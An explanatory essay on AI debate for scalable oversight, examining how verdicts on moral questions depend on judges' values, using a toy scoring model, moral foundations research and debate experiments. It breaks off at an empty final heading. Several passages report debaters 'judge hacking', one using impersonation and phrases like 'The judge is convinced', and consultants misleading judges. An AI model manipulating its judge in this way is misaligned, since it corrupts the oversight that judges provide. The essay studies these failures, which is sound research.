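# How AI debate verdicts on contested moral questions depend on the judges, and how debates may change the judges' values

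## What is AI debate, and how can its verdict depend on the judge?

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to check unaided. In the common method of training on human preferences, people choose the better of two outputs, and the method fails when they can no longer tell which is better. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Debate makes the judge's job easier because the opposing system is rewarded for finding flaws the judge would have missed.

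Most research on debate uses questions that someone knows the answer to. Contested moral questions, such as whether the law should let people sell a kidney, have no agreed answer to check a verdict against, because informed people disagree about them when their values differ. Two judges can fully understand the same debate about kidney sales and still name different winners. If their verdicts are then used as training rewards, the choice of judge partly determines which answer the AI learns to give.

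### The protocol

In the original version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". One side's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one network, so that as one improves, the other faces a harder opponent. This arrangement, called self-play, had already produced very strong Go and chess programs.

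Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali leads at first because it sounds warmer, but the Alaska side points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A debate like this follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. But if both debaters are strong and choose their best arguments, the outcome is evidence of how the other paths would have ended. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues leave the question of where that claim holds to experiments.

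Two practical details make the judge more important than is apparent from the protocol alone. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. And since human time is expensive, developers can train a second model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. The verdicts of a fairly small group of people may therefore be the basis for a very large number of rewards.

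The theory of debate shows exactly where the judge enters. Treat the judge as a function H that reads a debate and returns yes or no. For a question q and a debate of two statements, the result under perfect play is yes if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

that is, if the first debater has some statement x such that the judge still says yes whatever y the opponent replies. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". With enough turns, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time, even though H itself performs only quick checks. That theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem. With people, H is whoever sits down to judge. Put a different judge H′ in the formula and perfect play will find the answer that H′ accepts, which may be the opposite one.

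Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a fuller model, in which the error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. They suggest treating the judge as a parameter that sets the rules and payoffs, so changing the judge does not change the measure of truth. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they define the distance as the asker's dissatisfaction, which makes "truth" relative to one person. This works for choosing a restaurant, but it is much less clear whose dissatisfaction should count when the question is about kidney sales. Recent theory has mostly not addressed this problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, describes scalable oversight as assuming one function that encodes "our true preferences", but people who disagree would need several.

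In the first experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The task involved no language or moral questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They left open whether debate gives good results on moral questions when the judge is biased.

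### What experimenters compare debate with

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent and, in most versions, the judge can ask it questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debates, and there was some evidence that with more skilled debaters, accuracy rose under debate and fell under consultancy. A skilled advocate for the wrong answer can more easily mislead a judge when no opponent replies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

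*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither advocate sees the other's. Anything debate adds beyond double consultancy comes from the advocates refuting each other.

The largest recent test with people supports debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 participants in total. Among people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Under consultancy, accuracy did not improve (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

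Such comparisons only partly carry over to contested moral questions, where "the correct answer half the time" has no meaning. A year earlier, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had run both formats on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They had the consultant argue each side in turn and counted wins, since they could not compute accuracy. A win rate shows who persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge ought to have been persuaded.

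### Reflective equilibrium and the threshold

Debates on questions without an answer key still need a standard for judging their verdicts. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed using the answer a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They called this reflective equilibrium, a term from moral philosophy.

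The philosophical idea comes from John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. Suppose a woman holds that adults may do what they like with their own bodies, but also feels sure that a man who sells a kidney to clear a debt has been wronged. She can narrow the principle or give up the judgment, and neither automatically takes priority. On the more demanding version of the method, she must also consider a wide range of rival principles, and the arguments for and against them, before she can reach equilibrium.

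Debate might quickly bring a judge part of the way to reflective equilibrium. An opponent has a reason to raise awkward cases, missing facts and the judge's own biases, which she might otherwise find only after years of thought. However, Irving and Askell were unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans.

They also expected disagreement about good and bad actions to persist at reflective equilibrium, both between individuals and between cultures. Philosophers have long raised this as an objection to the method. Different people may reach conflicting equilibria, and one person may reach different equilibria at different times (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rawls accepted that where a person ends up may depend on the judgments she starts from or the course of her reflection. A long run of debates is also a course of reflection, except that someone else chooses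 the arguments.

When the answer to a question depends on such disagreements, Irving and Askell wanted an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to hold off and let people decide. A judge who must name a winner doesn't have that option, although Irving and Askell would allow ties.

They also described debate as an amplifier. If a judge has a bias but is willing to correct it once someone exposes it, honest debaters can win by exposing it, and the verdicts are better than the judge's unaided opinion. If the judge instead accepts any statement that flatters the bias, debaters win by supplying such statements, and training makes them supply more. So there should be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, which explains their interest in finding or training unusually good judges. They called the threshold model "only intuition".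 The region between harm and help might be very wide, and the threshold might differ for each question.

The evidence since then fits a sharp threshold rather badly. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.85% to 90.40%, while the accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be chance (p = .068). Still, the two judges had almost the same accuracy without debate, so if a threshold separates them, it is not one of prior knowledge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with feedback from an AI judge, a deliberately weakened judge gained more from extra rounds of debate than the standard judge did. With one additional rebuttal, training with the weakened judge nearly reached the accuracy that training with the standard judge had reached without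 it. If there were a sharp threshold, more debate should harm a judge below it. The weakened judge may still have been above the threshold for those tasks, or the benefit of debate may change gradually with the judge's ability.

### Error and disagreement

All these results measure ability against known answers, but judges also differ in other ways. Irving and Askell distinguished differences in how well people answer questions from disagreements that remain even when the quality of their answers is set aside. They cited Graham and colleagues, who argue that different political views come from giving different weights to the same fundamental moral considerations.

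Judge error includes missing a fallacy, misreading a claim and mistaking length for rigour. A debater that wins by exploiting systematic errors like these is judge hacking. In the AI-feedback experiments just mentioned, a debater trained without an opponent used impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats systematic human error as a weak point for debate and looks for protocols that reduce the damage.

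Better protocols, better training and more careful judges should all reduce error, but there is no reason to expect them to reduce differences in values. If two able judges weigh liberty and exploitation differently, a good debate may bring each closer to her own considered view, and their disagreement may stay the same or grow. Irving and colleagues tend to blur the distinction between error and differences in values in the original proposal. They ask whether debate can convince people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments", which presupposes a case where someone can say which sentiments are wrong.

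The line between error and values isn't always clear. A judge who rates a job applicant lower because of an African American-sounding name is giving weight to the name, but most people would call that a bias, not a value. Reflective equilibrium offers a rough test. A weight counts as an error if the judge would abandon it after seeing it clearly and thinking it through, and as part of her values if she would keep it. Nobody can fully carry out this test, so some of the sorting will be guesswork.

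### A scoring model

A small model helps to keep the different kinds of disagreement apart. It is purely an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a debate on paid kidney donation raises four considerations. Each has an argument strength, positive if it favours allowing payment and negative if it opposes it. Each judge has value weights, which say how much she counts each kind of consideration. Her score is the sum of weight times strength:

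score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

The judge votes yes if the score is above zero and no if it is below. Two judges, Ana and Ben, hear the same debate and agree on how strong each argument is.

| Consideration | Strength | Ana's weight | Ana's product | Ben's weight | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | +3 | 1 | +3.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Exploitation of the poor | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1 | −2.0 |
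| Liberty | +1 | 1 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sale of the body | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Score | | | +2.6 (yes) | | −2.0 (no) |

Neither judge has made a mistake. Judge dependence is the extent to which a debate's winner depends on who judges it, and here it is as large as it can be. A system trained on Ana's verdicts learns to endorse payment, and one trained on Ben's learns to oppose it. The original protocol lets debaters choose their answers, so two well-trained debaters facing Ana might both answer yes, and neither would argue against payment.

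A verdict depends on the judge's value weights and also on their factual assumptions, which affect the strengths they assign to arguments. If Ana came to believe that payment would mostly drive away unpaid donors, she would rate the lives-saved argument far below +3, and her verdict would change to no if that rating fell below +0.4. Ben would vote yes only if he rated the same argument above +7. So evidence about the supply of kidneys could plausibly decide Ana's verdict, but probably not Ben's.

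The score can start from the judge's prior belief, which is what she thinks about the question before the debate. Starting from −3, Ana would finish at −0.4 and vote no, even though the debate moved her toward yes. Priors can also distort the strengths she gives to arguments, because people tend to find an argument more valid when they already like its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that evaluators are unlikely to arrive with no opinion. That is one reason *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19.

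The last source is sensitivity to presentation. Suppose a third judge, Carla, has weights exactly halfway between Ana's and Ben's. Her score is +0.3, so she narrowly votes yes. If an eloquent speech made the sale-of-the-body argument feel like −2.6 instead of −2, her score would fall just below zero and she would vote no without having learned anything new.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless length, jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI model, so the average trick may have a smaller effect.

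In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. I would not rely on this difference, even though it is large.

It rests on only four stories. The true side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may have been easier to solve. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in their 2025 experiments, which used an AI judge and subjective questions. When debaters spoke in sequence, the second speaker had the advantage.

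An experimenter can't tell from a single verdict how a judge rated and weighted each argument. Ben's +1.5 for lives saved could come from a weight of 0.5 on an argument he rates at +3, or from a weight of 1 on an argument he rates at +1.5 because he doubts the figures. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to ask Ben about the facts directly, or watch how he treats lives saved across many questions. The model also leaves out people who don't add up weighted arguments, such as someone who believes that selling part of a body is forbidden whatever the benefits.

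Value drift is a lasting change in a judge's value weights over a run of debates, whether for better or worse. If Ben judged several hundred debates and his weights moved halfway towards Ana's, he would have Carla's weights, and his −2 on kidney sales would become +0.3. He would then vote yes on the same transcript he had voted against. Learning something new about kidney supply wouldn't count as drift, because it would change the strengths but not his weights. Being swayed by one good speech wouldn't count either if the effect faded by the next morning. Drift should also show up on questions he never judged, wherever lives, liberty or exploitation are at stake, and it should still be there weeks later.

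## How do culture, politics and moral intuition change which moral arguments people accept?

Ana's and Ben's value weights are made up, but psychologists have measured real ones for about two decades. Much of that work uses moral foundations theory. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns, and culture and experience affect how much weight they give each one. Irving and Askell relied on this theory for their point about political disagreement.

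The theory's founders compared lists of virtues from many cultures and picked out five widespread concerns with a plausible evolutionary origin: care for people who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers bodily and spiritual degradation. They call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In the kidney debate, exploitation of the poor falls under care and fairness, and sale of the body falls under purity. Liberty, which added a full point to Ana's score, isn't on the list, so even a perfect measurement of her five foundations would miss part of what decides her verdict.

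The theory also holds that moral judgments come from intuition, quickly and without effort, and that people mostly find their reasons afterwards. If that is right, an argument against selling the body will persuade a judge who already feels some revulsion at the idea, but may not move a judge who feels none, even one who follows every step.

### Left and right

In the first of four studies in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), 1,613 adults on a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their decisions about right and wrong, such as whether someone was denied their rights. Liberals rated care and fairness higher than conservatives did, and conservatives rated loyalty, authority and purity higher. On average, a person one standard deviation more conservative than another differed by a quarter of a standard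 deviation on each of these five foundations, so the gap was small between people with similar politics and large only between the extremes. The pattern was the same in the United States, in Britain and in a mixed group from other countries.

In the 2009 data, the average liberal gave the binding concerns some relevance, and people across the political spectrum agreed that care and fairness matter a great deal. Graham and colleagues called the differences "neither binary nor absolute". Early statements of the theory were stronger. In *When morality opposes justice*, for example, Haidt and Graham (2007) wrote that conservatives have many moral concerns which liberals don't recognise as moral at all.

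The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the second study, 2,212 people in the United States rated abstract considerations and also agreed or disagreed with more concrete statements. For loyalty, the association with politics was only 0.11 on the abstract ratings but 0.67 on the statements. One of the loyalty statements was that the government should improve the well-being of its own people even if other nations sometimes lose by it. That is close to a political position, so part of the larger gap may arise because the statements themselves measure people's politics.

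In the third study, people said how much money they would need to do unpleasant things, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. They could choose amounts from nothing to a million dollars, or answer "never". Conservatives wanted much more money than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or purity. But after adjustment for religious attendance and other background differences, they were also very slightly less willing than liberals to violate care and fairness, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. The finding that conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity therefore looks more solid than the finding that they put less on care and fairness.

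In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues later reviewed the many studies that compare people's questionnaire answers with their politics. Most of the samples in that review were American, as Castilla-Estévez points out in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*.

Critics also object that asking people to rate abstract principles does not suit a theory that treats moral judgment as fast and intuitive. If the theory is right, people may not know which considerations drive their judgments, and may instead describe the morality that fits their politics. Concrete cases produce more agreement. When people in Britain and the United States choose the worse of two specific wrongs, such as lying about days off or leaving a dog out in the rain as a punishment, left and right rank the wrongs in much the same order.

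The objection matters less for debate than for the theory. Graham and colleagues accepted that relevance ratings capture people's theories about their own judgments, and expected those theories to match the reasoning people use in moral arguments. A judge who reads two sides and gives a verdict is reasoning explicitly in this way, so the questionnaires might predict her verdict better than they predict her first reaction. But if the debate is about a specific case, judges from left and right may agree more often than we would expect from their questionnaire answers.

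### Between countries and within them

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire for use across cultures. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society most psychology volunteers come from. The main change to the theory was to split fairness into equality, the concern that people should receive equal treatment and end up with equal shares, and proportionality, the concern that rewards should match contribution. People can care about both or neither. Across 19 countries, the average correlation between the two was only 0.21, and in Belgium it was about zero.

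The new version has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people say how well each one describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. A care item reads "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." An equality item says the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and a purity item calls chastity an important virtue. Atari and colleagues gave the items to 3,902 people, about 200 in each country, in local languages and with samples balanced by age, gender and politics. These are the averages for five of the countries:

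| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Japan's averages are below Egypt's on every foundation, perhaps partly because Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale. That wouldn't matter much in the scoring model, because if a judge starts with no prior belief, multiplying all her weights by the same number leaves her verdict unchanged. Her verdict then depends on how the weights compare with each other. Purity averages only 0.19 points below care in Egypt, but 1.50 below it in Ireland. A debate that sets relief of suffering against bodily degradation should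 therefore divide Egyptian and Irish judges more than one that sets care against proportionality, which have similar averages in both countries.

Most of the variation is within countries, however. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about 30% of the variation in purity scores is between countries, compared with about 14% for care and about 10% for equality. Two random Irish people will often differ more on equality than the average Irish person differs from the average Egyptian.

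Religious affiliation explained 46% of the variation in purity scores but only 8% of the variation in care scores. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religion and country overlap heavily in this sample (94% of the Egyptians were Muslim), so these figures can't isolate the effect of religion alone.

When all six foundations were considered together, people who scored higher on care and equality placed themselves further left, and people who scored higher on the other four placed themselves further right. Equality and authority had the strongest links to political position. On a ten-point scale, people placed themselves about 0.57 points further left for each extra point on equality, and about 0.55 points further right for each extra point on authority. The shift for purity was only 0.13 points. Purity therefore adds little to a prediction of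 someone's politics once the other foundations are known, even though it separates countries most clearly. Equality differs a lot between left and right but little between countries.

The American division of moral concerns into two groups is also uncommon elsewhere. In the United States, people who score high on care tend to score high on equality, while loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality form a separate group. Atari and colleagues found two groups in only three of the 19 other countries they studied (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru). In the remaining 16, all six concerns formed a single group. A developer who recruited one liberal and one conservative in Cairo might therefore not get the same contrast in how they weigh these concerns as in Chicago.

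### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparing averages only makes sense if people who hold a value equally strongly also answer the questions the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If an Egyptian and a Chilean care equally about purity, but one reads "the human body should be treated like a temple" as a religious statement and the other as advice about diet, they will answer differently.

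A 20-item version of the first questionnaire failed the test across 27 countries, and researchers comparing Iran with the United States found that they could not directly compare the raw scores. They also had difficulty translating some items, such as one that calls acts wrong because they are "unnatural". However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports that the same five foundations appeared across 30 societies, although how closely individual items were tied to them varied by culture. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis divided the world into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

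Their own version did better. They measured the share of item settings that had to differ between countries to make scores comparable, and treated up to 25% as acceptable. The share was 5.3% for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages for purity. The worst item was the one about the body as a temple. This is a problem for the kidney debate, because it is the purity item closest to selling an organ. The difference between Egypt and Ireland on purity is so large that it would probably remain with a better measure, but smaller gaps are weak evidence of real differences.

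The foundations also don't specify whose interests matter, so two judges may both care about suffering but disagree about whether to include foreigners or animals. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covers 36 countries, reports smaller "moral circles" among people who had little trust in others or who saw their society as unequal and breaking down. Actual income inequality made no difference. A debate about factory farming or foreign aid could therefore divide judges with identical foundation scores.

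### Choices about who should die

In two very large online experiments, people made choices in particular cases. These choices are a little closer to verdicts than answers to questionnaires about what people value in general.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. They saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose who should die, for example three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal or three passengers including a boy. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

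People worldwide strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. People had only weak preferences about whether the car should swerve and whether to protect pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consisted of Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Across countries, players in individualistic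 cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and players in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

The clusters can make these differences look bigger than they are. Before sorting the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine preferences to have the same spread, so a preference that barely varies between countries influences the clusters as much as one that varies widely. The map shows which countries have similar preferences, but countries in different clusters may still reach the same decisions.

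Within countries, the players' backgrounds mattered little. Awad and colleagues compared 492,921 players who answered a survey by age, sex, education, income, religion and politics, and found that none of these reversed the average direction of any preference. The game hardly involves loyalty, authority or purity, where left and right differ most, which may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the questionnaire results. Large groups can also have similar averages even when the people in them disagree.

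The players were volunteers who found a popular website, so they don't represent their countries. Wide agreement also doesn't settle what is right. One of the three strongest preferences in the data was for sparing the young, but German ethics rules for automated driving forbid any distinction by age. An AI trained on the players' verdicts would learn this preference, which the German commission would consider a mistake.

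Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the same website to present 70,000 participants with versions of the trolley problem in which one death saves five people. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert the trolley, and the worker's body stops it. In Footbridge, he has to push someone in front of the trolley. Averaged across countries, 81% of participants supported the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support followed that order in all 42 countries.

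Levels of support varied across countries much more than the order did, especially in Footbridge. Average support for Footbridge is so close to half that even moderate variation produces a majority for yes in some countries and for no in others. Support for Switch would have to shift much further to change a national majority. Countries that share a moral pattern can therefore still reach opposite verdicts when people must answer yes or no and support is close to half.

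The same figures help to separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another would push the man. Two judges from the same country will disagree 48% of the time, and two judges from different countries will disagree 52% of the time. But if a large group from each country votes, the two majorities will give opposite answers. Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of a single judge's verdict, but it could decide the result when a reward is averaged over thousands of verdicts.

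Reputation may explain some of the variation. Support for the sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across 23 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid expressing opinions that make them look untrustworthy, and may stop holding them. If the pressure only affects what people say, a judge might vote differently in private. The sample is also a problem, since about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

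### When values change the facts

The differences described so far are in how much weight people give each consideration. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues argue that values also affect what people believe the facts are, because people tend to interpret evidence in ways that suit the groups they identify with. They call this cultural cognition, and they place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

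*They Saw a Protest* (2012) showed 202 Americans the same video of a demonstration that police had broken up, and asked them to act as jurors. Half were told that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside an abortion clinic. The rest were told that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a campus recruitment centre. Jurors with opposed values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked or threatened people. Jurors with the same values also disagreed with each other when they had been told different things about what the protest was about.

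In the scoring model, this means weights and strengths are not independent. Ben may doubt the figures on lives saved because he dislikes organ sales. His answer to a separate question about the facts would then look like a disagreement about evidence, even though his values partly caused it.

Critics of this kind of research accept that people's answers differ but question the explanation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments can't separate motives from prior beliefs. A juror who has read about blocked clinic entrances might expect anti-abortion protesters to block one, and interpret an unclear scuffle accordingly. That juror would be reasoning from experience, perhaps mistakenly, without any wish to protect a group. Kahan and colleagues assigned the protesters' cause at random,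 so their experiment is good evidence that the cause changed what jurors reported seeing, but much weaker evidence about why.

If judges reject evidence because they have mistaken expectations, a debater can correct those expectations with better evidence. But if they are protecting their group, they may resist the better evidence too, and a longer debate would only give them more to resist. To find out which is happening, researchers could have judges rate each piece of evidence before learning which side it helps. Group loyalty would then have little effect on their ratings, although any general distrust of the source would remain.

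### Which debates should flip

These studies measured people who had not heard an opponent reply, so they support predictions about debate verdicts rather than conclusions. The simplest prediction, which follows from the scoring model, is that judges with different values will reach different verdicts only when strong considerations conflict, and mostly when the weighted total is close to zero. If all the arguments point the same way, no set of positive weights can reverse the verdict.

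Verdicts should be fairly stable on whether to save more lives when someone dies as a side effect, as in Switch, and on whether to save a person or a pet. They should also be more stable on which of two acts is worse than on whether an act is allowed. For example, judges from many countries should agree that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley, even while they disagree about whether either is allowed.

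The majority view is likely to differ between countries more often on whether one person may be used as a means to save others. It is also likely to differ when a widely shared preference conflicts with a rule that some countries take more seriously than others, such as when a car must hit either a jaywalking teenager or an elderly woman crossing legally. Debates about sexual conduct that harms nobody will probably divide countries and religious groups even more, because they differ so much in how much importance they place on purity.

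Debates about equal shares should mostly divide people within each country. Whether a company should split a bonus equally or by effort sets equality against proportionality, and left and right disagree about both. Adding judges from more countries would probably change those verdicts less than adding judges from across the political spectrum. If Kahan and colleagues are right that people's values affect what they see as the facts, verdicts on how police ought to treat a blockade should flip when the protesters' cause changes, even if the rest of the transcript stays the same.

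Paid kidney donation combines several of these conflicts. Carla narrowly voted to allow it. She gives the sale of the body a weight of 0.6, and she would vote no if that weight were above 0.75. Differences in how much people care about purity, both between countries and between religious and non-religious people, could plausibly raise a judge's weight by that much, so majorities in Ireland and Egypt may well reach opposite verdicts on the same debate. Ana would change her mind only if her weight were above 1.5, so even a large difference in concern for purity might not change the verdict of a judge like her.

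## What happens when judges with opposed beliefs see the same debate?

In two recent experiments, people with opposed beliefs judged AI debates. Both used factual questions, so they are better evidence about the effect of prior beliefs than about that of values.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people for their views on the pandemic and chose 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

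Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. She then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that were debating the claim, or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time. After three rounds she answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
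|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Mainstream judges were right 15.2 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about 7 points in both groups after a debate (see table), but the groups responded differently to a consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the groups, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13), so even this contrast is uncertain.

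Consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled mainstream judges surprisingly easily. Of the mainstream judges who started with the right answer, only 39.5% kept it after hearing such a consultant, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Perhaps people who trust official experts also tend to trust an adviser that cites journals, although the experiment did not test this. Hearing an opposing debater seems to have protected mainstream judges, who switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates but 22.9% of consultancies.

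Judges also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25, so judges would have scored better after consultancies by doing that.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of judge dependence, though. The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard anything, so their opposed views of the pandemic had little effect on how often they were right about particular claims. They may still have been wrong about different claims. If two groups are each right 70% of the time and never make the same mistake, they disagree on 60% of the questions.

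### Judges who start out wrong

For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, unlike COVID-19, on which most people have strong opinions. They wrote ten questions on each development. They first asked each participant about the development in general, for example whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They called people with the correct general belief "grounded" and the rest "erroneous".

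The participant then chose between two more specific statements. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and decided such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false statement more plausible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three short turns each, without knowing what the judge believed. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect the verdict.

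Overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 grounded judges and from 20.0% to 44.4%, still less than half, among the 45 erroneous judges. Neither group's rise was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. The erroneous judges may have gained more because they started with lower accuracy.

The debate group's low starting accuracy calls for some caution, since guessing would give 50% and the consultancy group started at 51.25%. If many judges in the debate group had guessed badly, a second guess would have brought them closer to 50% whatever the debaters said. But then judges who started out right should have switched about as often as those who started out wrong. After the debate, 19 of the 54 judges who were wrong switched, compared with only 4 of the 38 who were right. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 wrong judges switched,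 as did 18 of the 41 right ones. Guessing can't easily explain why switching in the debate group was so concentrated among judges who started out wrong.

Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did, even though accuracy did not improve under consultancy. Average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 under consultancy and from 58.2 to 67.9 under debate.

Another 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which was not a significant gain. Final accuracy was almost the same as in the main experiment, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. However, the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit could carry over completely or not at all.

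### Do opposed groups move apart or together?

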